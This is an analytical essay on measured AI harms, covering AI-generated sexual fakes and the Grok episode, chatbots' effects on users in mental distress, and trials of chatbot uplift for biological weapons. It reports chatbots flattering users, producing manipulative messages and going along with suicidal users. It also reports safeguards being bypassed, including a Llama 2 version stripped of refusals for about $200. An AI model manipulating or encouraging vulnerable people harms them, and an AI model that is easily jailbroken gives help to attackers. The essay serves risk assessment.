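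In September 2023, more than twenty girls in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, learned that boys they knew had made and shared fake nudes of them. The youngest girl was 11. A youth court later put 15 minors on probation for a year. In October, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey found out that male classmates had done the same to them, and one of the girls, aged 14, campaigned with her mother for new laws. Schoolboys could therefore make such images by 2023, though two cases can't show how often they did.

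### The Foundation's later counts

The IWF's figures for later years have risen unevenly. *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (The Independent, 2026) gives the number of reports with realistic AI material, and *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (The Independent, 2026) gives the number of videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives the number of still images for 2025 and 2026.

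| IWF count of AI material | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic material | 42 | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | – | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Videos | – | 13 | 3,440 | – |

The 2024 figure for still images is inferred from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which reported 8,029 images and videos combined for 2025, 14% more than the year before. That implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. The 14% rise therefore combines a drop of about a third in still images with an enormous jump in videos. The 40% "surge" in the 2026 headline compares six months with the twelve months of 2025, so still images were appearing at 2.8 times the 2025 rate.

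Because of these swings, no single year's total should be given much weight. A single web page can hold thousands of pictures, and the totals depend on where analysts look. But the growth in reports and videos is too large to be explained only by where analysts looked. In 2023 the IWF also warned that the material threatened to "overwhelm the internet", and by its own count that hasn't happened. The 491 reports with realistic AI material in 2025 were about 0.16% of the 312,030 reports of abuse imagery that its staff confirmed that year.

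### A million reports that were something else

American internet companies must report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports on to police. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a figure of 1.5 million for 2025, an apparent three-hundredfold increase in two years.

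More than 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning the material it used to train its AI models. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traced the confusion to a box on the reporting form labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it both for new AI-made pictures and for old photographs found in training data. Amazon told reporters that none of its reports concerned AI-made images. Its scanner had automatically flagged material as matching known pictures of real victims, and many of the matches were false positives. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had set the scanner loosely on purpose. For six months, newspapers and a press release for a US Senate bill had treated the first of these figures as evidence of a surge in AI-made images.

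In April 2026, NCMEC's statistics page, *Generative AI (GAI)*, still listed 1.5 million reports for the year. By August, NCMEC had removed Amazon's reports, leaving "more than 400,000", divided as follows.

| What the 2025 reports described | Number |
|---|---|
| A link to AI, with too little detail to say what it was | more than 200,000 |
| Use of AI on an abuse file, without a written request | more than 145,000 |
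| Attempts to generate material from a file and a written request | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | more than 3,000 |

Even the corrected series exaggerates the growth. The form had no box for AI until October 2023, so the 4,700 for that year is surely too low. Amazon set up its reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, and Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If the division ticked the AI box on all of them, those reports make up nearly half of the 67,000.

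The reports also undercount AI-made material. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made between 2023 and 2025, but the companies that submitted them had marked only about 11,000. Abuse with AI tools has probably grown a good deal since 2023, but these reports can't show by how much. The firmest figure is NCMEC's count of more than 275 identified children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-made material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

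### What young people report

Children can report nude or sexual pictures of themselves to Report Remove, a British helpline. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counted 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed at least some of the images were faked, and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the images were illegal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports. A child can't always tell AI from ordinary editing. The helpline has asked about fakes only since 2025, so some of the increase may come from children learning that the option exists.

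Surveys reach young people who never report anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, found that 15% of high-school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the 2023–24 school year. The share who were victims could be much lower, because many students can know of the same case. If one girl in a school of 1,000 is targeted and 150 students hear about it, the survey would record 15%. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, also asked respondents about their own experience in a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, published in 2025. About one teenager in eight knew someone who had been targeted, and about one in 17 said it had happened to them.

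If the one-in-17 figure is right, more than a million American teenagers would be victims. The estimate is based on a few dozen answers, and some respondents may have been thinking of crude photo edits. But even if it is ten times too high, there would be more than 100,000 victims, and NCMEC has identified a few hundred.

### Grok

Until the end of 2025, someone who wanted a fake nude usually had to find a specialised website. On 29 December, X (formerly Twitter) added a feature for editing photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could publicly ask Grok to remove the clothes of a person in a picture. The Independent reported that X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added further limits on 14 January.

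The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the center's estimate for sexualised images of children at 23,000.

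The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction. "Sexualised" is also a wider category than "illegal", since it can include a person in a bikini. These numbers are therefore hard to compare with those of the IWF, whose analysts judge each image against the law. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the estimate does. Neither estimate establishes how many of the adults were real people who had not agreed. If only a tenth were, one product would still have produced about 300,000 such images in 11 days.

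### Why sexual fakes spread further than political ones

There is good evidence that people wanted such images long before ChatGPT, though generative AI made them faster to supply. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Lakatos writes that editing photos to make people look undressed began as a custom service on small internet forums and became an automated business.

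Demand alone doesn't explain the difference, because people also wanted political lies. But Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out in 2023 that there were already more of those online than anyone read. A boy who wants a nude picture of a particular classmate can't find one online, however much pornography there is, so someone has to make it. This is an inference, but it follows closely from what the tools do, and it explains why the argument about demand held up for propaganda but not for these images.

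A sexual fake can humiliate a girl even if everyone who sees it knows it is false, whereas a political fake has no effect until it changes what many people believe. The sexual fake only has to reach her class, or just her if the sender wants to blackmail her. NCMEC has seen offenders make a fake nude of a child who refused to send a real one, then threaten the child with it. The fact that sexual fakes can do harm without being believed may explain why they spread further than election fakes, but no study has tested this.

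The third reason is that images became cheaper and easier to make. Jack Stubbs of Graphika, quoted in Graphika's *Explicit AI Deepfakes*, considers it a major cause of the growth that anyone can now make images cheaply, though this is an expert's opinion, not a measurement. The Grok episode is better evidence. Users' desires can't have changed much in the last week of December, but the effort required fell to a short message, and millions of images followed. Political fakes became cheaper too, but a campaign, unlike a 14-year-old with a grudge, could already afford a few hundred dollars for a video editor.

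Slow growth in traffic to the specialised sites is weak evidence against this. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Lakatos counted visitors rather than visits, and covered 34 sites, so the two figures can't show a trend since 2023. They suggest that the specialised sites were no longer growing fast by 2025, and that the next large increase came from a general-purpose chatbot.

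### The law

British law already covered AI-made child abuse images through acts of 1978 and 2009, which apply to realistic fakes and to drawings. The government has since made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create such material or to distribute the adapted model.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to publish an intimate image of a person without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. The act has also required platforms, since May 2026, to remove such an image within 48 hours of the victim's request. But it does not forbid making such an image of an adult or selling the tools to make one, which means it mostly helps after an image has been published. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

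Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has, and the record so far supports her doubt about adding more. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X over Grok in January 2026. By October it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images after users told it that the people shown had not consented. Undressing services have also relied on larger companies to reach customers. Indicator found at least 9,156 adverts for them on Facebook and Instagram over a few months in 2025.

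### What kind of risk this is

The harm to the person pictured can be severe, and it can last because copies are hard to remove from circulation. The NSPCC, the charity that runs Childline, says children who contact the helpline about fakes are often frightened and ashamed. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after being blackmailed over sexual images. It does not link these deaths to AI, but they show how dangerous such blackmail can be, and offenders no longer need a real picture to attempt it.

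Sexual fakes are probably the clearest case of dispersed harm that the new tools have produced. Even if they humiliated a million teenagers, they would not meet the definition of a catastrophe in California's law or in the forecasting tournament.

The Grok episode only partly fits that label. The victims were as scattered as in earlier cases, but the images came from a single feature that one company had switched on and a few of its managers could have quickly switched off.

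## Chatbots and users in mental distress

When a troubled person confides in a chatbot, the danger is mainly to the user, whereas a fake nude hurts someone who may never have used the software. Outsiders usually learn of the danger only if the user or a relative makes the conversation public. Three cases became widely known in 2023, and none involved ChatGPT.

### Three cases from 2023

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, spent about two hours testing the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot produced declarations of love and messages urging him to leave his wife. Roose had steered it away from ordinary use by asking about a "shadow self", and the worst effect he reported was trouble sleeping that night. The transcript is solid evidence that a product on the market could generate manipulative messages its maker had not intended,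 but not of how such messages would affect someone lonely or unwell. Microsoft blamed long conversations and within days limited them to five exchanges.

In March the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, a father of two, had killed himself after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot called Eliza on an app named Chai. The Future of Life Institute's staff cited his death that month. The man had become desperately anxious about climate change. According to his widow, the chatbot went along with his idea of sacrificing himself so that AI could save the planet, and she believed he would still be alive without it.

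The messages La Libre described are good evidence that the chatbot responded badly to a suicidal man, but weaker evidence that it caused his death. He was already in serious distress, which could have led him both to the chatbot and to suicide, and no court tested the widow's account. She may well be right, but one case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

The third case was Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association was promoting as it prepared to close its human-staffed helpline. At the end of May the association withdrew Tessa because Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, published its advice to her to count calories and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer a day. Such advice is common in diet plans but dangerous for someone with anorexia. The association confirmed that Tessa had given this advice, but nobody has established whether it made anyone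 ill.

Tessa had earlier reduced worries about weight and shape in a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of eating disorders. But the researchers tested a version that could only give prewritten replies. The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI, so people were using a version that the trial had not covered.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Something similar happened to ChatGPT on a much larger scale. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence. It analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the product, from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2025.

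Dai and colleagues used software to find the topics instead of choosing them in advance. The software turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a program that finds recurring patterns in such numbers, then learned 128 features and described each post using only four of them. A language model read examples of each feature and named it. One name was "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". The researchers discarded 42 features that were too generic, too rare, or about pictures or product releases, and had the language model check every post for the other 86.

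To work out when the changes happened, the researchers calculated each topic's share of the daily posts, smoothed it over 30 days and fitted a line made of straight segments. The line could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamplings of the posts and accepted a bend only if it appeared in at least half of the resamplings.

Most of the findings show ChatGPT becoming an ordinary product. Posts about basic use declined, as did speculation about the technology's future and comparisons with Google search. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while complaints that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%.

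Posts about emotional use had appeared by March 2023 but remained few until OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Posts about therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of all posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Mostly different people wrote about the two topics, and only 364 of the roughly 5,000 posts on either topic were about both.

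GPT-4o could plausibly have had this effect. It was more conversational than its predecessors, and it became known for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training on people's ratings can encourage this, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o absurdly flattering, and later said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

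The dating is inexact. Because the line could bend only on release dates, a rise that began a few weeks before or after 13 May might still appear to start that day. OpenAI had introduced a memory feature in April, and the May release also gave free users a much better model than before. Dai and colleagues do not formally claim a cause. Their data also show only what people chose to post on a forum whose members are disproportionately young, male and educated. Posts about therapy are not reports of harm, and many expressed gratitude.

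### What a monitor could have caught

Dai and colleagues also tested how soon an outsider could have noticed the change. They built a monitor that checks each day's posts and raises an alert when a topic has grown by more than 5% over its earlier level, while limiting the chance of any false alarm to 10%. The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, about six months before the flattery episode made GPT-4o's behaviour a public issue. But OpenAI had already noted in August 2024 that some testers seemed to be forming a bond with the model.

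The researchers chose to watch therapy because they already knew it mattered, so the October date somewhat overstates how well a real monitor would have done. It would have had to follow dozens of topics, and someone would have had to decide which alerts to take seriously. According to the researchers' tests, though, watching more topics would typically have delayed the alert by only a few weeks.

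The monitor's failures are more relevant to the first year. When it used features learned from ChatGPT's first 16 weeks, it never raised an alert about therapy, because those features were too crude to recognise the later posts. The October alert depended on features that the software had relearned in April 2024.

If GPT-4o caused most of the rise, even a perfect record of the first year could not have shown how large the rise would be, because the model did not yet exist. The first year did reveal the kind of danger, since the Belgian case had many of the features that later appeared in lawsuits, including a vulnerable user, weeks of conversation and a chatbot that agreed with him.

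### A rare condition among many users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", but they still involve many people.

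| Weekly users | Signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) | Signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million (November 2023) | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave the figure in the middle row at the time. The other two rows assume that the rate never changes, which is doubtful because the users of 2023 were different people using a different model. If the share of users in distress grew as much as the share of therapy posts did, the first figure in the table would be about 35,000 instead of 150,000.

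The table counts people who seem to be in distress, not people ChatGPT has harmed. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, so a weekly rate of 0.15% is not evidence that ChatGPT users are unusually troubled.

The count of people in distress is uncertain because small detection errors can greatly distort the count when a condition is rare. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide and the detector catches 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, or about 600 people, it would flag 1,500 per million, or 0.15%, and two in five of those people would not be planning suicide. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. The detector will also miss people who only hint at what they intend.

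How many people come to harm depends on how ChatGPT responds. If it responded badly to one in a hundred of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week. Most would presumably recover, as people do after bad advice from a friend.

Even a serious effect of chatbots on suicide deaths would be hard to detect. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no influence, and many of them would have used ChatGPT in their last weeks. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths, spread across the world and too few to detect in any country's statistics. A 1% fall would be just as hard to detect. In the first year, with 100 million weekly users, a 1% rise would have meant 90 more deaths.

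### The lawsuits

Courts examine individual deaths, so they can consider messages that statistics leave out. In the first prominent American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had started using the app in April 2023. He died before GPT-4o was released, so the problem can't have started with that model. Companion apps already posed the danger to a smaller audience during ChatGPT's first year.

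In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's main claims proceed, and the parties later settled. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, which matters because makers of defective products face stricter liability than service providers. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's point of view, says the question remained open. Both descriptions are defensible, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and no court went on to test them.

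Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and blamed his "misuse" of it, since its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. As Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people around him had not answered his pleas. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to work.

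The argument about terms of service does little to explain Adam's death, because a rule in a contract doesn't stop a suicidal 16-year-old from using ChatGPT. Adam's history is a more serious point, because if he had been suicidal for years, ChatGPT did not create the danger, though it could still have made his death more likely. No one can tell from the chat logs what he would have done without ChatGPT, but they do record what it wrote to him, which is far more than outsiders knew about the Belgian case at the time.

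In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve such suits, including Raine's. Five of the eight described in the original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Some suits also allege harm to other people, including one about Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His family says ChatGPT had fed his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a parallel suit by Soelberg's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling was about whether two cases could run at once, so it did not decide who was right.

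The litigation was still growing in late 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. This may be easier to win than a claim over a death, since the states might not have to prove why any particular person died. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

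The number of lawsuits doesn't reliably indicate how many deaths chatbots have contributed to. A family sues only if it finds the messages and can get a lawyer, and some families who sue may be wrong about the cause.

### What the companies changed

The lawsuits and publicity led companies to change their products. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had begun sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower model that followed its safety rules more consistently, and it announced stronger protections for teenagers (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 that November.

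In an October 2025 paper, OpenAI estimated that its updated GPT-5 model fell short of the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often than the August version. More than 170 clinicians had helped write ideal answers and rate responses. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, an automated grader classified 92% of the new model's responses as acceptable, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI had introduced the August version to replace GPT-4o, so changing the model had not been enough to solve the problem.

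The company produced these figures by testing its own product against rules it wrote. The clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses, so even experts often differ about what a good answer is. None of the figures measures whether fewer users came to harm.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a later case. Habib's parents say in their suit that on 30 March he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, that he died 23 days later, and that he had no history of mental illness. These allegations are untested, but if they are correct, the danger continued after OpenAI removed the model most often blamed for it.

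### The users who say it helped

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, and many users were furious. Dai and colleagues found that at least 30% of the posts complaining about the change that week involved emotional use of the chatbot. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. Some of this anger may reflect unhealthy dependence, but people also get angry when they lose something that was good for them.

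Many of the forum's users describe relief. Among posts about therapy, 20% also included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Users typically said that ChatGPT was patient, free and always available, while a therapist was expensive or hard to find. These reports are sincere but biased, because people who died can't post and someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may also describe that as help.

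Trials give better evidence, but so far they have mostly tested specialised tools. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot they had built for treatment. They gave it to 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders for four weeks, while 104 others were put on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, much more than in the waiting group. But people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make any treatment look better. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a reply was unsafe, which nobody does for most ChatGPT users.

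Whether a general chatbot does more good than harm probably depends on what it replaces. ChatGPT may leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have seen a doctor, but better off if they would otherwise have told nobody. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million people a week includes both groups without separating them.

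## Tests of help with biological weapons

For biological weapons, there are no chat logs, lawsuits or victims to examine. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March, knew of no reported case in which anyone had misused biology with the help of AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* described the same situation in 2026. In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had started a project to misuse biology without being told to.

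This clean record provides limited reassurance, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and biological attacks were already very rare before chatbots existed. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the American think tank RAND, cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 involved a biological weapon, and they killed about nine people in total. Because that averages less than one attack a year, the rate could have doubled in 2023 without anyone noticing.

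One reason biological attacks are rare is that people who want to kill on a large scale seldom have the biological expertise or the resources to do it. Some people fear that AI will supply the expertise. Researchers can test this without waiting for an attack by giving volunteers a chatbot and measuring how much it helps them.

### Better than what?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better someone does a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Suppose 30 of 100 volunteers with a chatbot produce a workable answer. If 28 of 100 volunteers with only a search engine also do so, the chatbot has added two successes. If only five do, it has added 25. Without the search-engine group, researchers can't tell how much the chatbot helped.

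The comparison group needs internet access because a would-be attacker has it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that online sources held more dangerous material than the researchers had realised. One of RAND's teams was encouraged when its chatbot helped it find a dangerous toxin, but Wikipedia covers the same toxin. California's law likewise excludes information that anyone could have found elsewhere.

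Uplift also depends on the user and the version of the model. A professional may benefit from advice that a beginner can't follow or check, and a model that refuses dangerous questions will help less than the same model with its safeguards removed. Even a large uplift may leave a beginner with almost no chance of success.

### Two exercises without an internet-only group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described the first widely discussed test, a one-hour classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4, Bing, Bard and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that experts consider threats and pointed to published methods for obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded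 that as soon as scientists credibly identified an agent capable of causing a pandemic, chatbots would make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

The exercise can't support that conclusion, because no group spent the hour with only a search engine. The participants could also search the web on their own devices, and they had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and not a rigorous experiment. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a beginner through reliably causing a pandemic. One of the four viruses would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists, and they thought the other three were unlikely to cause one. The exercise did show that the safeguards of early 2023 were easy to get around.

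In October 2023, two of the same researchers published a second test with new colleagues, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus while openly pretending to have malicious intent. The participants had one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, a language model that Meta had published for anyone to download. The original version almost always refused, while the other, whose safeguards outsiders had removed for about $200, nearly always tried to answer.

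None of the participants obtained everything they needed, though one came very close. Everyone used both versions of the model, so the study measured the effect of safeguards, not what a chatbot adds to information already on the internet. The researchers wrote that existing publications held enough information to work out several routes. The study is still useful evidence about publishing models, since it shows how cheaply someone can undo the developer's precautions.

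Whenever participants had missed a piece of information, the researchers questioned the unrestricted model themselves and found that it could provide the answer. However, the researchers knew what to ask, which a beginner often doesn't.

### RAND's fifteen teams

RAND ran the first of these tests to include an internet-only group. In summer 2023, Mouton and colleagues had teams of three researchers play terrorists and write plans for a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The teams worked on four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Three extra teams with different backgrounds brought the total to 15.

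Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. Mouton and colleagues then combined the biological and operational scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan that scored 8 on one and 2 on the other would get 4 instead of the ordinary average of 5, which makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

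The four internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the eight teams with chatbots averaged 3.30, a difference that chance could easily produce. No plan came near the "satisfactory" range, because all of them had serious flaws.

The study found no clear difference, but some real effects could plausibly have produced the same scores. A standard calculation from the twelve published scores gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan to 4.3, which still means multiple flaws on RAND's scale. The study is therefore decent evidence that these chatbots did not turn ordinary teams into competent planners, but it can't rule out modest help, or a lot of help for an unusual team.

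Differences between teams were larger than any effect of the chatbots. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or chatbots scored lowest and third lowest, although both had a chatbot. A team skilled at getting around safeguards scored highest, at 5.24, but only four experts assessed its plan. Its plan also did not go through the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND's researchers attributed the team's success mainly to careful reading of scientific papers.

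The safeguards also affected the results. One chatbot refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. RAND tested the chatbots as sold, and an unrestricted model might have helped more. Walsh objected to the wording of RAND's announcement that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, because the study tested only planning. According to the report, laboratory work would probably be harder than planning.

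### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, January 2024. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists in that half got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, and the students got the standard one. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a weapon. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

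| Average gain with GPT-4 | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. The lack of significance depends on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI used it because, at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant by chance when there is no real effect. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.1% if all of them count.

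According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy. Walsh reports that critics thought the correction inappropriate. They had a point, because the correction guards against false alarms, and in a test for danger a missed effect may do much more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI made that argument too. But the estimated gain is the same with or without the correction, and the company admitted that it didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous.

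The biologists' larger gain is hard to interpret. They may have gained more from GPT-4 because they could judge its answers, or because their version didn't refuse to answer. The scoring may also have hidden some of GPT-4's help, since a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones. Longer answers might have raised the completeness scores even where GPT-4 users hadn't found anything new.

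The trials by RAND and OpenAI give the best evidence about the first year's tools, since OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The tools apparently gave little or no help with planning beyond what the internet already offered, but neither trial asked participants to make anything.

### Precautions in 2025

The models then improved quickly on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialties, according to a post for the evaluation group METR (2026). In later results from the same test, experts averaged 22% and the latest models, working on their own, scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

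Developers had meanwhile set thresholds for adding safeguards. The lower threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known biological agents, and the higher one concerns help with new agents. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, and in July OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online. Both companies took these measures as a precaution, saying they could no longer rule out that a beginner could make a weapon with their models, though they did not claim to have shown it.

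Anthropic based its decision partly on its own trials, in which beginners planned better with the model. By 2026, developers treated the lower threshold as reached and the higher one as not reached in their system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. "Reached" here refers to the protections a company applies and doesn't mean that anyone has watched a beginner succeed.

### Beginners in a laboratory

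By mid-2024, researchers were moving from written tests to practical ones. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory had begun assessing in July how well GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks. The largest trial of this kind came a year later. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half had only the internet. The others also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off.

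The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless one. Participants got a goal and a stock of materials but no instructions. The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
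| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, estimated afterwards from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

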